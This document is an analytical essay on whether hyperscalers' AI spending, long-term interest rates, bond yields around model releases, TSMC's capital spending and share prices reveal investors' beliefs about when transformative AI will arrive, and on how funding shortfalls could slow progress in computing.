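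A company that builds in stages also needs to decide in advance what would make it start the next stage. Sarma and colleagues recommend setting explicit triggers for reconsidering plans, such as AI systems automating more than half of AI research. Signed contracts and high chip rents would be better triggers for expansion to serve ordinary demand. A company that already had power and buildings could respond to either kind of signal by ordering chips, whereas one that still needed a grid connection might have to wait years. But rivals would see many of the same signals, so chips could be scarce and expensive by the time even a prepared company ordered them.

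## How beliefs about timelines and funding affect each other

Some rivals, suppliers and investors treat the hyperscalers' purchases as a forecast of when transformative AI will arrive. If companies that know AI well are spending about $800 billion a year, they may know that it is close, and anyone who assumes a ten-year delay is disagreeing with the best-informed buyers. Investors' beliefs about timelines also affect how much money AI companies can raise, which may change how fast they make progress.

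### Whether the spending reveals a belief in early AGI

In 2025 David Cahn wrote in *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina* that "nothing short of AGI" would justify the building then proposed for the coming decade, with talk of 100 or even 250 gigawatts of data centres. He made an exception for Microsoft and Amazon, which seemed to him to be aiming at wider use of existing models. His targets were Oracle, Meta and CoreWeave. *The amount that's been bet on AI*, a July 2026 post also published as *The biggest bet in history*, extends the inference to all five hyperscalers:

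1. For the equipment to earn its required return, AI must save customers about 24% of the wages for work it can help with, within about four years.
2. Merely good AI will not bring in enough money, because open-weight models follow about eight months behind at a twentieth of the price.
3. The companies' finance departments know all this and would not risk such losses for the labs' sake.
4. The companies therefore probably expect AGI soon.

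Wachter and Wachter put the starting point in similar terms, writing that the firms "risk bankruptcy unless expected profits grow commensurately".

The claim about wages does not imply AGI, and a company could accept every number in the argument while expecting only very useful AI. Savings of that size would be extraordinary in four years, but they would fall far short of an industrial revolution, and customers abroad would make the target easier to reach.

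The claim about competition is weaker still. According to the post, either AGI arrives and the leading labs keep their lead, or governments ban open-weight models, or competition removes the profits. This leaves out the possibility that the leading labs stay a few months ahead for years without reaching AGI. Cheap models also do less harm to hyperscalers than to the labs, because hyperscalers can rent computing to whoever runs those models.

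Cahn's claim is weaker now than when he made it. At that time, ChatGPT and Anthropic had combined revenue of about $17 billion a year. By the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualized revenue of $108 billion. He also thought progress in new models had tapered off, which the models of 2026 have disproved. He may still be right about the largest proposals. At $41 billion per gigawatt, 250 gigawatts would cost over $10 trillion, about twice what analysts expect the hyperscalers to invest through 2030.

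A company's spending on AI infrastructure is evidence that its board expects AGI soon only if boards without that belief would be less likely to spend as much. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that the board expects AGI soon, and that such a board would spend this much with 90% probability. If other motives would lead any other board to spend this much with 60% probability, seeing the spending should raise the observer's estimate only to 39%. If they would do so with only 10% probability, the estimate should rise to 79%.

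### Demand, rivalry, founders and spare cash

Current demand explains a lot of the investment. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* collects what executives told investors in late 2025. Andy Jassy said that Amazon was earning money from new capacity as fast as it could add it. Google's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, expected supply to stay tight through 2026. Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta kept building what it thought was an aggressive amount and then finding profitable uses for more, especially in its core business. Executives have an interest in describing demand as strong, but Ashkenazi's forecast was correct, and rental prices for three-year-old chips rose during 2026.

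Rivalry can push the industry's total investment above what any shared forecast would support. The July post acknowledges in passing that the companies may all know someone will lose, and each may hope it is someone else.

Founder control matters most at Meta, where Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes and can act on his own view of superintelligence even if most shareholders disagree. But it cannot explain the five companies' total spending, because no founder controls Amazon or Microsoft, which together plan to invest about $390 billion in 2026, roughly half of that total.

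Plentiful cash explained AI infrastructure spending better in 2025 than it does now. Managers who pay for a project out of profits face fewer questions than those who must persuade lenders. But the four largest firms' free cash flow fell by 70% in the year to September 2026, and they kept building with borrowed money. Their borrowing is stronger evidence of confidence than their earlier spending of idle cash.

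The hyperscalers may simply be confident that customers will keep coming. Their spending is good evidence that they expect several more years of strong growth in demand, but it reveals little about when they expect transformative AI. Meta is a partial exception, since Zuckerberg has said that the company is building early in case superintelligence arrives sooner than expected, though preparing for that possibility doesn't mean he expects it.

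### What long-term interest rates imply

Bond prices reflect the views of many more investors, most of whom have no AI product to sell. In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in *AGI and the EMH* that expectations of early transformative AI would raise real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. People have little reason to save if they expect to be much richer soon or expect AI to kill everyone, so borrowers have to offer higher rates to attract the remaining savings.

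The standard formula, known as the Ramsey rule, is

r = ρ + g/σ

where r is the real interest rate, g is the growth of consumption, and ρ measures impatience, including the chance of dying. The remaining term, σ, measures how willing people are to move consumption from one year to another. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 2% a year gives an interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% a year gives 31%.

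Chow and colleagues then allowed for uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive. In their model, growth is 1.8% a year until it does. After that, there is an 85% chance of 30% growth a year and a 15% chance of extinction. The table shows how much different timelines would add to the 30-year real interest rate.

| Chance of transformative AI | Rise in the 30-year real rate, percentage points |
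|---|---|
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 |
| 45% by 2043 | about 3 |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 |
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 |

The actual US rate ended 2022 at 1.6%, below even the 2.8% that the model gives with no chance of transformative AI. The split between growth and extinction hardly affects the predicted rate, which rises only from 5.8% to 6.3% as the chance of extinction goes from 0% to 100%.

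Low 30-year interest rates count against transformative AI arriving in 2040 as well as in 2030, because they would be high even with a ten-year delay. If everyone knew that 30% growth would begin in exactly ten years, the ten-year rate in this model would stay at 2.8%, but the average rate over 30 years would be about 22%.

The 30-year rate has risen since. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), a podcast recorded that March, Halperin put it at 2.75%, the highest in 20 or 25 years but still within the normal range. He attributes the rise since the pandemic mainly to monetary policy and the fight against inflation, though he thinks heavy borrowing for data centres probably contributes. He says growth of 5% a year would be hard to detect in interest rates, so the evidence rules out only confident expectations of something far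 more extreme. He finds it plausible that AI companies will make a lot of money in the next few years without economic growth anywhere near 30%, a scenario close to the steady-growth path.

### Why rates might stay low anyway

The later paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023), supports the theory with yields on inflation-linked bonds and forecasts from 89 countries. Higher expected growth has generally gone with higher real rates. But the data contain nothing like a jump to 30% growth, and the paper describes cases in which this link would not hold. If AI keeps leading to new things to buy, an extra dollar might stay as valuable to people as before, so they would still want to save. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) similarly objects that economic growth comes in different kinds.

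Unequal gains are a more serious problem. Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, models an economy in which AI automates most work. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. Shares would have to return over 20 percentage points more than safe bonds, compared with six today. Chow and colleagues had answered an earlier form of this objection by arguing that rich investors matter most in setting prices, and that 30% growth would be impossible without broad benefits. Maresca's result for 11% growth suggests that their answer does not cover milder transformations.

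Even without such extreme inequality, risk can keep safe interest rates from rising much when expected growth is high. In Wachter and Wachter's model, long-term growth averages about 7% a year, but the safe rate rises by only about half a percentage point, because investors also want protection in case the growth doesn't come.

In Horwich (2026), *How is AI influencing interest rates?*, Alisdair McKay of the Minneapolis Fed doubts that many people connect a richer economy with becoming richer themselves. Far-sighted investors could still move interest rates, but a bet against long-term bonds can lose money for years before it pays off.

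Low interest rates are reasonable evidence that most investors do not expect explosive, widely shared growth soon. They are much weaker evidence about whether AI could transform the economy while most of the gains go to AI's owners.

### Bond yields around model releases

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) looked at changes in yields instead of their level. They took 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released a major model, and added up the daily changes in US government bond yields around each. To test whether the result could be due to chance, they repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates, keeping the number of dates in each year the same.

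Yields fell around the releases, by more than a tenth of a percentage point for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall usually began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because outside testers often get early access. For the period from 15 trading days before a release to 15 after, random dates gave a result this extreme only about 4% of the time, after correcting for testing many bonds at once. With 30 days on each side, the figure was 13%, so the result for the longer period could reasonably be due to luck.

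The median Metaculus forecast for AGI moved earlier around the dates of 17 releases and later around the dates of 13 others. Yields fell significantly only around the first group, in both the shorter and the longer period. The pattern holds if any one date is removed, but removing certain pairs or trios makes it statistically insignificant. One of the dates, 14 March 2023, came four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed.

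The direction is the opposite of what Chow and colleagues' theory predicts. Read through a simple version of that theory, each release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or about 1.5 points over all 30. It seems odd that investors would become so much gloomier about growth after good news about AI, and economists have proposed other explanations:

- People who hold safe bonds may expect AI to lower their wages while shareholders gain, as in Maresca's model.
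- Wealthy households may save much of what they gain from AI shares, which increases the supply of savings.
- Faster growth may improve the US government's finances and so make its bonds safer.

Faster growth would improve government finances because tax revenue grows with the economy, but most federal spending does not. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (Kung, Lustig and Paron, 2026) estimates that an extra 0.1 percentage points of annual productivity growth would raise the value of US government debt by $1.3 trillion and lower yields by about 0.7 percentage points. The ten-year yield fell by 0.09 percentage points over 15 days around the 17 releases in a 2025 draft of Andrews and Farboodi's study. If better government finances were the only cause, each release would have raised expected growth by little more than 0.01 percentage points. But Andrews and Farboodi found no clear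 change in the price of insurance against a US government default, which is evidence against the government-finance explanation.

Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reports that yields fall around releases of closed models but rise around releases of open-weight ones. This fits the explanations based on who benefits, because closed models leave more of the gains with their owners. It is hard to reconcile with the idea that yields simply measure the speed of progress.

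Later work confirms that AI news does not explain the recent rise in interest rates. In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) studied estimates of the natural rate, the real short-term rate that would prevail without temporary disturbances. These estimates have risen by about one percentage point since 2020, but four of them fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points across the three-day periods around AI releases. News about government deficits accounted for about a fifth of the overall rise, and central bank meetings accounted for none of it. The cause remains unclear, so the rise in interest rates since 2020 is not evidence that investors have shortened their timelines.

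### TSMC's caution

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, and its doubts limited how many chips everyone else could buy. Its capital spending rose sharply in 2021 and then stayed roughly flat, dipping slightly in 2023 and 2024, even though ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. A new chip factory takes two to three years to build, so the factories TSMC did not start in 2023 were missing in 2025 and 2026, when its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said customers were telling him that chips, not electricity, were the bottleneck.

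| Year | Hyperscalers' capex, $ billions | TSMC's capex, $ billions | Hyperscaler dollars per TSMC dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 226 | about 30 | 7.5 |
| 2025 | 381 | 41 | 9.3 |
| 2026 | about 795 | 54 (middle of January plan) | 15 |

Wei told investors in January 2026 that he was "very nervous" about whether AI demand was real, and that investing carelessly would be a disaster for TSMC. He had spent several months questioning his customers and their customers. Nearly all of a chip factory's costs come from building and equipping it, so they hardly fall if customers stop ordering.

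Stratechery argues that TSMC passed the risk to the hyperscalers, who lose sales when they cannot get chips, rather than removing it, and that only competition from Samsung or Intel would make TSMC build faster. However, TSMC's caution has helped investors who fear a ten-year delay, because the shortage raised rents on chips they already owned and kept them from buying even more. That protection may end when the new factories add significant supply, which Wei expects in 2028 and 2029. If progress stalled in 2028, the extra chips would arrive just as customers stopped wanting more.

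Companies that make chip-manufacturing machines have even more reason for caution. Suppose a chip maker replaces 10% of its machines each year and adds another 30% to expand. If it stops expanding, its machine orders fall by three quarters, even though it still sells as many chips as before. A machine maker that expanded for the boom would then have most of its factory idle.

None of this shows that TSMC expects transformative AI to come late. It underestimated demand over the following two or three years, and a company with long-lived factories needs to be surer of future sales than one whose chips pay for themselves in four years.

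### Share prices and the cost of money

Share prices respond quickly to AI news, but often for reasons unrelated to timelines. On 27 January 2025, Nvidia's shares fell 17% after the Chinese lab DeepSeek showed it could build a strong model cheaply. If anything, that was good news for progress, but investors feared labs would need fewer chips. In February 2026, the research firm Citrini published a fictional memo from June 2028, in which AI replaces office workers so quickly that consumer spending collapses. Share prices fell soon afterwards, and some commentators blamed the memo. Halperin was not convinced by its economics, since someone has to receive the income from whatever the economy produces. Alphabet's shares fell 13% in October 2026 after disappointing earnings.

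Andrews and Farboodi found no lasting pattern in Nvidia's shares or the S&P 500 around model releases. A fall in AI shares could mean that investors expect slower progress, faster progress with worse consequences, or smaller profits for one company.

A fall in AI share prices could also mean only that interest rates have risen. At a discount rate of 8%, a payoff of 1 with a 4% chance of arriving each year is worth 0.333 today. That value falls by about 8%, to 0.308, if the discount rate rises to 9% or if the yearly chance drops to about 3.6%. An investor can look at other assets to tell these cases apart. Higher rates would also hurt long-term bonds and property, whereas doubts about AI would mostly hurt AI companies and their suppliers.

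The two causes are not fully independent, because optimism about AI can raise interest rates. Horwich reports that the five largest data-centre investors may soon account for about 20% of US private investment, which totals about $5.5 trillion a year. So far, weaker housing investment has offset much of this pressure on interest rates. The S&P 500 also rose by 80% between November 2022 and July 2026. McKay estimates that shareholders spend about three cents of each extra dollar of wealth, which adds between 0.5% and 1% of GDP to yearly consumption.

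If investors lost confidence in AI, these pressures would reverse and borrowing might become cheaper, but this would offset only a small loss of confidence. In the example, a fall in the discount rate from 8% to 7% would make up for a drop in the yearly chance from 4% to 3.5%, but not for a larger one.

Lower share prices matter most to companies that need to sell shares. If Anthropic had received 13% less per share in its November listing, it would have raised about $10 billion less. The fall in Alphabet's share price did not reduce the cash it uses to build.

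### Why computing cannot keep growing this fast

Rapid growth in computing is one reason to expect transformative AI soon, and that growth depends on rapid growth in spending. Each new generation of chips does about twice as much work per dollar as the last, so if one arrives every two years, a dollar buys about 41% more computing each year. Computing can grow faster than that only if spending also grows.

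The table starts from $800 billion of spending in 2026. To show how slower growth might affect timelines, it also uses a 5% chance of each doubling of computing bringing transformative AI. The 5% is invented, so only the comparison between rows matters.

| Yearly growth in computing | Yearly change in spending | Spending in 2030, $ trillions | Yearly chance of arrival | Chance within ten years at that pace |
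|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourfold | +183% | 51 | 9.8% | 64% |
| Threefold | +112% | 16 | 7.8% | 56% |
| Twofold | +41% | 3.2 | 5.0% | 40% |
| 1.4-fold | None | 0.8 | 2.5% | 22% |
| 1.1-fold | –22% | 0.3 | 0.7% | 7% |

If AI computing grew fourfold a year, it would require spending more than the whole US GDP by 2030, and threefold growth would require about three times all current US private investment. Computing could double every year until about 2030, but this would become very hard to pay for soon afterwards. A single lab can grow faster than the industry for a while by taking a larger share of its computing. But OpenAI and Anthropic already account for about a third of the AI computing coming online in 2026, so together they could gain a one-time increase of at most threefold this way.

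People who expect transformative AI by 2030 should therefore not simply move their forecast back a few years if the technology hasn't arrived by then. In the example, the yearly chance of its arrival falls from 9.8% to 2.5% if computing grows fourfold a year until 2030 and spending then levels off.

In some forecasts, the yearly chance of transformative AI instead rises over time. Chow and colleagues used probabilities that rise from 2% a year before 2030 to 4% a year after 2036, based on the work of Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who estimated when computers would match the computing power of the human brain. The yearly chance can rise even while growth in computing slows if the amount needed is roughly known and still some way off. If nobody knows how much is needed, fast growth reaches more of the possible amounts each year, so the chance falls when growth slows.

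### How lost confidence could prolong the wait

A missed date could also lead investors to cut funding, which would slow growth in computing further. OpenAI would be affected first. It spends more than twice what it earns, so without new money it would have to cut costs by more than half. It would probably cut research before the computing that serves paying customers. Neoclouds would find it harder to borrow, and the hyperscalers would build less for tenants who might not be able to pay.

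In the table's last row, spending falls by 22% a year and the yearly chance of transformative AI arriving drops to 0.7%. Such a decline would not last a decade, but even two or three years of it would slow progress. The slowdown would seem to confirm investors' doubts, even though their own withdrawal had caused part of it.

Cahn worries that too much money now could instead make AGI less likely over the next ten to twenty years. Labs offer PhD students so much money that they leave universities. At the labs, they work towards goals one to three years away, and company politics favours ideas that most colleagues already accept. If AGI needs an unusual idea that takes ten years to develop, a funding cut might help by sending some researchers back to slower work. But many of them would have less computing power to test their ideas, so the net effect is hard to predict.

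Better algorithms are a good reason to expect a milder slowdown. The price of a given AI capability has fallen about threefold a year. Better chips explain perhaps 1.4-fold of that, and software and other savings explain the remaining gain of roughly twofold. If those savings count as extra computing, computing would still grow threefold a year with level spending. The yearly chance in the example would fall from about 15% during the boom to 8% afterwards, a drop of about half instead of three quarters. But researchers need computing to find better algorithms, so these gains would probably slow too.

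AI systems that do AI research could make the slowdown matter even less. In Gan's model, a lab whose AI can automate machine-learning engineering needs only another 18 months. If labs reach that point by 2029, they might finish before money runs short. But the 18-month estimate depends on computing continuing to double every six months. A lab that reached the same point in 2033, with computing growing by 41% a year, would take much longer.

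Revenue is the best protection against a loss of confidence, because a company that pays for its own growth does not need investors to believe in its timeline. If the labs' yearly sales reached almost $1.5 trillion in 2030, a 60% margin would leave about $880 billion, enough to pay for roughly three quarters of the capex that analysts expect. Sales of about $585 billion would leave only about $350 billion, and the builders would still depend on other profits or on investors' confidence. On the plateau path, sales would stop growing just as investors lost confidence, so the labs would lose both sources of money for growth.
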